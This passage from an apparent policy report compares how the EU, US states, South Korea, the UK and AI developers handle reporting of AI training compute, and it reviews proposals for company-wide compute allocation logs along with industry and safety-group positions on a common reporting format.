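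Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks this is too weak. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or disclosure of incidents. It lists ten gaps that the government should close, including the lack of compulsory incident reports and of powers to halt a model's release. Compute reporting is not on the list, although a law that closed those gaps could easily include it.

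The questionnaire for the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI does not appear to ask for a compute total. The code came out of the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the questionnaire in February 2025 so that companies could report how they apply it. The questions are mainly about how companies manage risk, and companies answer them in prose. The OECD publishes the answers in one place, which the EU had not done for its training-data summaries by January 2026.

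### One model in seven regimes

Suppose Fennimore's next model takes 3×10^26 FLOP to train, with more than 10^26 of that in pre-training. The company's revenue has passed $500 million, and it offers the model in every jurisdiction in the table. Fennimore would need to know the model's total training compute under the rules in the EU, California, New York and South Korea, but only the European Commission clearly expects to receive the number.

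| Regime | Threshold | Compute figure requested | Recipient | Public access | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Over 10^25 FLOP | Total, with a description of the method | European Commission | The model goes on a public list; the figure can stay confidential | None required; a voluntary form exists |
| US federal proposal of 2024 (lapsed) | Over 10^26 operations in a training run | None in the first notice; later questions could have asked for it | Bureau of Industry and Security | None | Email, then a questionnaire |
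| California | Over 10^26 operations | None | The public; Office of Emergency Services for risk summaries and incidents | Transparency report only, with redactions allowed | Seven required items, no template |
| New York, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | None so far; the new office could probably add one | The public; Department of Financial Services for other filings | Transparency report and a list of companies that have filed | Disclosure statement in a form set by the office |
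| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | Not settled in August 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Unclear | Notice still in draft in August 2026 |
| UK | None | None | AI Security Institute, if the company cooperates | No duty to publish | None |
| Hiroshima Process | None | Apparently none | OECD | Answers published | Questionnaire with prose answers |

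## What do developers disclose now, and is one figure per model enough?

The developers of the leading AI models do not publish how much compute they used for training. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published other figures about their research, including some about computing power, but each company chose its own measures, so outsiders can't compare the results. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, want companies to report how they divide all their computing power, regardless of which model it goes to. This would cover a lot of work that per-model totals miss, but two companies could easily put the same work in different categories.

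### What outsiders know about each model

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written for the research site Our World in Data, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) chart the training compute of notable AI models since 1950. Developers supplied only a few of the figures. Most are Epoch AI's estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

The gaps are worst for the newest models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) reports that half of all models, most of the missing ones being frontier models, are absent from the chart of training computing power because researchers couldn't estimate their totals. On a separate timeline of leading models, none has a total from its developer, and almost every one from the past year also lacks an outside estimate.

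If Epoch AI estimated a model's training compute at 10^26 FLOP and were wrong by a factor of 30, the true figure could be as low as 3×10^24, well below the European threshold, or as high as 3×10^27, far above the American ones. The leading companies generally also keep secret the parameter and token counts that would allow a better estimate.

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want the totals because outsiders can't tell how much of models' improvement comes from more compute and how much from better methods, a concern that has little to do with thresholds. More compute requires chip factories, power plants and data centres, which can take years to build, while better methods don't. If a company's new model were far better than its last one but took the same compute to train, progress could continue even if the supply of chips stalled. If the compute had risen tenfold, a shortage of chips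 or electricity might slow progress considerably.

The Our World in Data writers also argue that companies could publish the totals immediately, since they already track them. Ritchie says companies have to know the figures for regulatory reporting. This is true of companies that signed the documentation part of the EU's code of practice, but a company subject only to California's rules would just need to know whether a model was above the threshold.

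The closest recent equivalent to a company figure is Sam McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models. It gives only an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for an unnamed group of them, so readers can't determine any particular model's compute or tell whether the limit includes synthetic data.

### Anthropic's split between safety and other research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down together a few days earlier. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help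 monitor the speed of AI development*).

Safety research took about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the part of R&D that AI systems led, the safety share was about 12 per cent. One week is a short sample, and the safety share would be lower in a week with a large training run than in a week without one.

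Anthropic describes the 6 per cent as conservative because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. It also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of effort. Fifty people studying the internal workings of a small model may well use fewer chips than one engineer running a large experiment.

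A percentage also doesn't give the amount spent, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the total. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $760 million a week. Safety research got about $23 million in the July week if half of that spending went to AI R&D, and about $37 million if four fifths did.

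The spending figures became public when Anthropic, which plans to sell shares, filed largely audited accounts in October 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing does not show how much the company pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power. They want the US securities regulator to ask for more. But even complete accounts would be hard to convert into FLOP, because the hourly price of the same chip varies between contracts.

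### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, is mostly about how staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of labour for every one that humans did. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company notes that its compute had grown a lot over that time.

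The figures on computing power cover one episode. On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. The following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2 per cent. That rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

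Readers can work out some proportions from these figures. If Astra-class models started with 100 units of capacity, they lost 59.2. Other models gained 85 per cent of that amount, or about 50 units. Since this was a 17.2 per cent increase, they must have started with about 293. Astra-class models therefore had roughly a quarter of the capacity before the restrictions, and total capacity fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI reasonably concludes that researchers redirect compute when a rule blocks one use of it. But the calculation doesn't give the number of chips, and it covers only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, not pre-training or serving customers.

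In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that companies could agree on limits based partly on loss, and not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

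Two companies' loss curves can be compared only if both companies test on the same text and use the same unit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 3,000. If one company's software cuts the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,500, the first model's loss per token is 2.4 and the second's is 2.0. The second model then looks better, though both predict the passage equally well. Reporting loss per character would fix this.

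Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss also doesn't show how much compute the company needed to achieve it. If companies published loss and training compute together, outsiders could see how much less compute each new model needed to reach a given loss. This would answer much of Our World in Data's question about compute and methods, at least for pre-training.

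| Published figure | Period | Unit | What a comparison would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for safety research | One week in July 2026 | Share of AI R&D compute | The total, and a common definition of safety research |
| OpenAI's compute for reinforcement learning | The week after 7 August 2026 | Change in allocated chips | The starting amount, and figures for other uses |
| R&D that AI leads at Anthropic | August 2026 | Share of work, 26% | A common list of tasks and an independent judge |
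| Agents' work at OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | Agent-workdays for each human workday, 3.1 | A common way to count an agent's working time |
| Pretraining loss at both companies | Several years | Error in predicting text | The same test text and unit |

The third and fourth rows cover the same subject, but a reader can't convert one figure into the other. An agent that works all day on small tasks assigned by a person adds to OpenAI's figure, even though AI isn't leading any of the work. In preparing their figures, Anthropic used a scale of automation from Epoch AI and OpenAI used a list of research tasks from the same group, so the two companies may find it easier to agree on a common method than the table suggests.

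### What a total for each model leaves out

Some totals leave out part of a model's own training. For example, a pre-training figure for Thomson, the legal model, would have omitted the 44 per cent of its training compute that went into reinforcement learning. A better counting rule solves this problem, but even the broadest rule in force covers only the work that went into a particular model. It excludes the large amounts of compute that companies use to run models and test research ideas.

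Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much compute a set of per-model totals could miss. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, which is less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Training five models with that much compute each would account for about 4 per cent of the quarter's spending. The comparison is loose because prices have changed and the spending includes infrastructure, but a better price estimate is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

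Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate from outside how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for R&D and for inference. Epoch has to separate this from the compute they own because some of them mainly rent chips from other companies, and an estimate based on a company's own data centres could badly understate what it uses.

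Research experiments may matter a great deal for the pace of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how fast a company improves its methods:

Progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company quadruples its research compute and keeps its labour (both human and AI) the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Its per-model compute totals don't have to change, because the extra compute goes into experiments that never become part of a released model.

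Tadepalli was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the previous year and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on that equation. Data on research compute would make the disagreement much easier to settle.

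### The AI Futures Project's proposal

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports, ideally with government help. Each report would break down the company's compute by use, such as AI R&D, safety research and serving customers. Lifland would like the reports to be public but does not consider that essential.

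The argument starts from the aim of slowing AI development. If a government required approval before each large training run, a company could evade the rule by training on chips officials didn't know about, or by describing a training run as something else. To enforce the rule, someone would have to account for all the company's chips, not just those assigned to the declared run. Lifland thinks the same is true of nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips, including a rule that companies wait before using a new model internally.

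Lifland also argues that limits on training runs alone would leave companies free to keep improving their methods. They could then make a sudden jump once allowed to train again, or someone could steal the unused improvements. A company-wide report would show whether research had slowed as well.

Lifland has only medium confidence in these arguments. They are strongest for people who want governments to be able to slow AI down. An official who only wants to know whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP needs much less information.

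### How the log and the report would work

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn the idea into a fairly detailed design. It starts with a log of every job that uses the company's chips. Each entry gives the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | User | Model | Data | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
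| R&D | Person who owns the job | None | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents that this job started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Yes | Tokens | Transcript; whether the material feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Yes | Tokens | Transcript; any R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Yes | Tokens | Transcript; the work it monitors |

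The log would leave out transcripts from customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep. A sample entry for a training job lists 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, the owner's name, the training program and the dataset.

The company then converts these hours into one unit, such as "H100-equivalents", and must choose which measure of chip performance to convert by. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but moves data from memory about 40 per cent faster, which helps when generating text. Suppose a company uses H100s for 100,000 hours of research and H200s for 100,000 hours of serving customers. Research is 50 per cent of its compute if it converts by arithmetic speed, but 41 per cent if it converts by memory speed. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, which is sensible, but a reader would also need the hours for each type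 of chip to redo the calculation.

Chip-hours avoid some of the problems with counting FLOP. The company doesn't have to estimate utilisation or decide how to treat recomputation, because a busy chip-hour counts the same either way. Each training stage's share of the total can also differ between the two measures. Fennimore used 240,000 chip-days for pre-training. If its reinforcement learning ran at only 10 per cent utilisation, that stage took another 139,000 chip-days, which would make it 13 per cent of the FLOP in the two stages but 37 per cent of the chip time.

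Next, the company sorts the work, using AI for some of it and people for the rest, and estimates how much of its compute was idle. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on methods and data, training better models, and running models internally to support either. The example in the proposal looks like this:

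| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Even this invented example can be read in more than one way. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), in the copy on the AI Futures Project's blog, describes the 2 per cent as part of the 19 per cent for customers, but the figures add up to 100 only if the 2 per cent is separate. The proposal's preview image puts capabilities R&D at 66 per cent, which apparently includes the 2 per cent.

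The example also shows why Anthropic's 6 per cent is hard to interpret without more context. Suppose all the "other R&D" in the table is safety research. It makes up 4 per cent of the company's total compute but 6 per cent of its R&D compute, and adding the safeguard classifiers brings safety work to 8 per cent of the total. The company could honestly publish any of these three figures as its safety share.

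Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would contain the split, a summary of the method, the conversion ratios, possible mistakes, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects the company classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. They want companies to publish the report first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements.

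### Choosing between the two reports

Supporters of a per-model total can reply that it is one number, that companies already have it, and that existing laws already depend on it. It also doesn't require anyone to decide what a piece of research is for, which a company-wide report would require constantly. Suppose a team builds a program that spots errors in another model's reasoning. The company could use it to catch dangerous answers, or to score answers during training and make the next model more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, this would count as capabilities work, but another company might well call it safety research.

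Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a longer definition and also concede that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research go uncounted, and they would not worry much about activities that use little compute. This is practical because a company could concentrate on classifying its largest jobs. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because they want companies to be free to use compute on safety and because outside access to models spreads information about what the models can do.

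Per-model totals also require judgement, such as how much of a parent model's compute to count after distillation, but an official can add or remove the disputed part if the filing is itemised. For a capabilities share, the official has to examine the projects themselves.

The random sample of projects would help with this. If a reader judged that 6 of the 30 described projects were actually capabilities work, the best estimate would be that a fifth of the compute in that category was misfiled, but with so few projects the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 34 per cent. That is enough to expose a company that mislabels most of its research, but not one that mislabels a little. A company would also have much more reason to mislabel research if a law limited its capabilities work than if it only had to publish a number.

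Detailed reports may also reveal information that companies want to keep from competitors. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its October assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may have had little to do with compute. Still, companies would probably object less to publishing a few broad percentages than descriptions of 30 projects every fortnight.

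A company-wide report could give the shares of compute used for R&D, serving customers and monitoring, and the share left idle, without dividing the research into safety and capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example, outsiders would learn that R&D took 68 per cent of the compute, the figure Tadepalli's argument mainly depends on. Some uses would still be hard to classify, such as generating text during reinforcement learning, which Dean and Larsen call internal inference but a company might call training. A short definition could settle that without anyone judging the purpose of the research.

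The per-model total is the better starting point for a regulator enforcing a compute threshold, because a split of the whole company's chips would not show whether Fennimore had passed 10^25 FLOP. For anyone trying to work out how fast the industry is moving, a rough company-wide split is probably more useful than another precise total for a finished model. Companies could produce both from largely the same records. To calculate each model's total from Dean and Larsen's log, a company would need to add fields for utilisation and for the model that each R&D job is training.

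## Who supports and who resists mandated reporting formats?

Hardly anyone has publicly opposed a common way of reporting training compute. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, two large technology trade associations asked for a consistent method of counting, and safety groups asked the department to collect more information. These groups disagreed mainly about how often companies should report, who would see the reports and what else companies would have to disclose. Many organisations that campaign for or against AI laws have no stated view on a compute format, and their position on a bill doesn't reliably predict what that view would be.

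### What industry told the Commerce Department

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents internet, technology and telecommunications companies. In its comments on the proposal, CCIA (2024) accepted that developers would have to report and did not object to the compute thresholds. It asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for consistent guidance on measuring compute, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's principles. It also wanted BIS to write a standard questionnaire through open consultation. This is close to asking for a reporting format, although CCIA did not propose any fields.

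The Software & Information Industry Association has nearly 400 members in software, publishing and data. SIIA (2024) argued that compute thresholds cannot work unless developers measure compute in roughly the same way, and recommended that BIS "mirror" the Forum's principles. But it wanted BIS to let companies give open-ended answers to some safety questions, partly because developers often put safeguards in the product as well as in the model. Officials could then have compared the compute figures fairly easily, but not the safety answers.

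The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took no position on thresholds or counting. It wanted yearly reports, confidentiality and more specific instructions. A detailed form would have helped make the instructions more specific, but the Chamber didn't ask for one.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the main case against compute thresholds. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), it welcomed collecting data on the AI industry but argued that BIS should select models by performance. It also warned that the rule could burden open-source projects, which often have no clear owner. Open-source developers' own views on a compute format are hard to find.

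The Frontier Model Forum would also prefer thresholds based on what models can do, but supports compute thresholds as a stopgap. It wants clear standards for measuring and reporting compute, but its brief lets each company choose its estimation method and does not include a reporting form.

Cloud providers have said more about export controls than about reporting. In early 2024, Microsoft suggested that the Commerce Department make providers check who their customers are instead of restricting cloud exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). The software trade group BSA and the National Foreign Trade Council objected that new cloud controls would contradict advice BIS gave companies in 2009 and 2011. None of the three appears to have proposed a format for reporting customers' compute.

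### What safety groups asked for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, supported quarterly reports but thought they would miss some training runs. If a company decided on 20 April, after its April report, to start an 80-day run, it would finish around 9 July, before its July report. MIRI (2024) wanted companies to report such unplanned runs promptly, for example within a week.

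MIRI considered training compute an imperfect measure but the best available. It expected thresholds to fall, because the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. It suggested several pages of questions, which covered the chips in each cluster, their power use, new training techniques and the share of each cluster used for training, but not the total compute used to train each model.

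The Future of Life Institute wanted a fixed format for reporting red-team tests. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed nine categories of information about these tests, including the method, the raw data and any discarded results, so that officials could compare companies. Chaudhry also proposed that developers report the hardware they used for training and that data centres register the number and type of their chips, but did not propose a rule for counting training compute.

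Casper and colleagues come closer to a complete compute format. They propose itemised reports and suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish documentation templates to go with them. Dean and Larsen propose the most detailed fields, but for a log of all a company's chips rather than a report on one model.

Recent campaigns have mostly been about other requirements. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged the Senate to require binding safety standards and independent audits. Their letter doesn't mention training compute. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026).

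### Who signed the EU code

Signing the EU's code of practice was a more concrete choice for companies, because its transparency chapter includes the compute fields of the Model Documentation Form. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission gives no reason for the lower number.

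xAI signed only the safety chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), which cites Reuters. Its stated objection is to the rules in general and does not single out the compute fields.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. That objection doesn't apply to recording compute, because the Act itself requires developers to document the computing resources they used for training. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories, and appear to have given no public reason.

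A full signature is only weak evidence that a company wants a common format. Signatories promise to record the information but can use their own document. They also had other reasons to sign. The Commission offered them less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

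In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work follows the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said the company wants to be "extremely transparent" (Ritchie), but OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing power it uses to train its models.

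### State laws and federal bills

The arguments over state laws are even weaker evidence of views on formats, because neither California nor New York asks for a compute total. Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal law. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress also lobbied against it.

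The best-known opponent of New York's RAISE Act was Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund wants one national AI policy and campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act. It appears to have taken no position on how companies should report compute.

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the bill would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but let the evaluators certify themselves. It would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws.

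The White House prefers voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta and xAI had earlier rejected all or part of the European code.

Of the bills now in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing a reporting format for compute. It would let the government set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Compute is the obvious input to limit, and officials could hardly enforce a limit without a rule for counting compute. The sponsors do not appear to have proposed such a rule.

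| Organisation | Reporting to the government | Compute thresholds | One fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Accepts it, once or twice a year | No objection | Wants consistent counting and a standard questionnaire |
| SIIA | Accepts it, once or twice a year | Accepts them if developers count consistently | Wants common counting, but some open-ended answers |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Wants it once a year at most | None found | None found |
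| Center for Data Innovation | Sees value in it | Opposes them | None found |
| Frontier Model Forum | Wants clear standards for it | Accepts them for now | Proposes counting principles, but no form |
| Microsoft, as a cloud provider | Prefers customer checks to export controls | None found | None found |
| MIRI | Wants more of it | Supports them, with regular updates | Lists questions, but no form |
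| Future of Life Institute | Wants more of it | Uses the 2023 order's cluster threshold | Wants set categories for red-team results |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Wants compulsory audits and disclosure of AI use | None found | None found |
| Anthropic | Supports transparency laws | Recommends 10^25 FLOP | None found |
| OpenAI | Signed the full EU code | None found | None found |
| xAI | Rejected the EU's transparency chapter | None found | None found |
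| Meta | Rejected the EU code | None found | None found |
| Leading the Future | Opposes state AI laws | None found | None found |

### Trade secrets and leaks

CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce worried that competitors or journalists could obtain the reports through freedom of information requests. The 2024 proposal already offered some protection, because BIS would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential under the Defense Production Act (Locke Lord, 2024). But officials can release such information if they decide that withholding it would harm the national defence, so the trade groups had some reason to ask for an explicit exemption.

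Confidentiality rules don't help if someone steals the reports. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government systems and criticised BIS's plan to use email. Companies often send an encrypted attachment in one message and its password in another, so an intruder who gets into the mailbox has both. SIIA suggested a secure portal like the one the US cybersecurity agency uses for declarations about software security. BIS would keep the data in an isolated system and limit who could see it.

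MIRI agreed that much of the information was extremely sensitive, but argued that this did not justify weak reporting. It proposed three levels of confidentiality. The strictest would cover secrets about training methods, the location of model weights and security details. The next would cover information that officials could share with trusted agencies, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The lowest would cover general information that would do little harm if it became public.

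MIRI did not say where training compute belongs. A single total could probably go in the lowest level, because a competitor can't work out a training method from one number. A breakdown by training stage would reveal more, such as how heavily a company relies on reinforcement learning, so it fits better in the middle level. Other parts of the proposed reports contain more dangerous material. For example, the raw red-team data that the Future of Life Institute wanted could include a model's instructions for carrying out an attack.

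A short form with numeric fields would leave out most of this material. SIIA's requests conflict, because it wanted BIS to collect as little as possible but also to allow long explanations, which could easily contain more secrets than the compute figures.

### The cost of reporting

CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all considered BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year per company much too low, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber said a report would need input from lawyers and from the staff who run computing infrastructure, build and test models, and forecast customer demand.

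This is plausible for the full questionnaire, but the cost would still be small for the companies involved. If the true burden were ten times BIS's estimate, or about 3,300 hours, a company would spend roughly $670,000 a year on reporting at $200 an hour. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for one 10^26 FLOP training run cost about $70 million, a hundred times as much. Compute figures should be among the cheapest parts of the report to produce, since companies already track the chips they use.

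SIIA worried that quarterly reports would burden start-ups in particular. Few start-ups could afford a training run or cluster large enough to require reporting, and BIS expected at most 15 companies to have to report. A legislature can also spare smaller start-ups by adding a revenue test, as California's did in SB 53, initially at $100 million and later at $500 million.

The Center for Data Innovation has a better point about open-source projects. BIS wanted to know who possessed a model's weights, but anyone can download an open model's weights, so its developer could not list everyone who has them. A compute total is easier to report if one organisation trains the model, but if volunteers trained it on their own machines in several countries, it might be unclear who should add up the total.

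The yearly reports proposed by CCIA and SIIA could greatly reduce companies' work, but officials might then learn about a large run many months after it finished. CCIA also made a more promising suggestion, to let a company that had already reported a model or cluster confirm that nothing had changed. Combined with MIRI's proposal for prompt notices of unplanned runs, this could reduce paperwork without leaving officials uninformed for long periods.

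### A format that goes out of date

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53. He worried that the precise tests it required would be too rigid and "quickly become out of date". SIIA had a similar concern about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, because developers can game them and the field keeps adopting new ones.

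These arguments apply much less to a count of operations. A test that was difficult in 2024 may be trivial now, but 10^25 FLOP is still the same amount of arithmetic. Developers do change how they spend their compute, however. A form with a separate field for each stage of training would accommodate a shift towards reinforcement learning, for example, better than one designed only for pre-training.

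MIRI went further and warned that counting operations might stop being the most useful measure. It therefore wants regular revisions, as do Casper and colleagues, who suggest they could happen every three or six months. That may be too often for a reporting format. CCIA asked for predictable surveys and enough time for consultation before any change, and officials would struggle to follow a trend if the definitions changed every quarter. Yearly revisions that added new fields but kept the old ones would be easier for companies and still let officials compare one year with the next.

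Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. They propose gathering evidence through disclosure laws such as SB 53. This works best if companies report the evidence in comparable ways, so there is a case for agreeing on units and basic fields fairly early, even while the thresholds are in dispute.

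A law can also make it hard to introduce a format later. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden state frontier AI laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could have strengthened them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can "evolve in time". The same objection applies to a law that doesn't let an agency set a format for compute reporting.

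### One national rulebook

Industry groups also argue that different state laws would force companies to prepare several versions of the same report. In November 2026 the trade group CCIA was still calling for a single set of national rules, after technology companies had lost on the issue in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had similar aims, and their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

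Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. They fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. The current federal bills are closer to their position, since none would override stronger state laws.

Conflicting state rules on compute reporting are still mostly a future problem, since California and New York have nearly the same definitions. Companies would have a stronger complaint if New York added a compute field and California later added one with a different counting rule.

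Congress could prevent that without overriding the rest of the state laws. It could prescribe one form and one counting rule for any compute report, and leave states to decide which companies must file and what safety measures they must take. SIIA sought something similar internationally in 2024, when it asked BIS to align its reports with the EU code, which was still being drafted, so that companies would not have to duplicate work.

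### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Large developers may favour a common format if they can help write it. They could make it fit the records they already keep and exclude compute they would rather not count. Rivals that keep records differently would then have to adapt.

Some evidence suggests that this was happening in 2024. BIS sent its first survey to AI companies in January. In May the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its counting principles. By October two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA, were urging BIS to use them. The companies most likely to file reports had therefore written the counting rule that the associations recommended. Casper and colleagues consider that rule too lenient.

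European officials were open about the industry's role in the code of practice. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, encouraged companies to sign it by saying that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But independent experts drafted the text, and the Commission's own counting rules are stricter than the Forum's in places. For example, they include private synthetic data, which the Forum's brief doesn't address.

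None of this shows that the large companies wanted a format in order to hurt smaller competitors. A small developer below the threshold has nothing to file, so the form would not burden it. Meta belongs to the Forum but refused to sign the European code, so large developers don't automatically support rules that their industry helped write.

The Forum's critics also have connections. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted BIS to collect more information, employs one of the three researchers behind the stricter counting proposal and funds the other two. A regulator would do better to consider each exclusion separately. Excluding recomputation is reasonable, but excluding discarded versions mostly benefits companies that can afford to train several and keep the best.

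## Can anyone check the figures that companies report?

Officials can check a company's compute figures against each other, and sometimes against electricity meters and cloud bills, but they can rarely prove that a total is correct. A standard form doesn't change this by itself, because a company can still enter a wrong number. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

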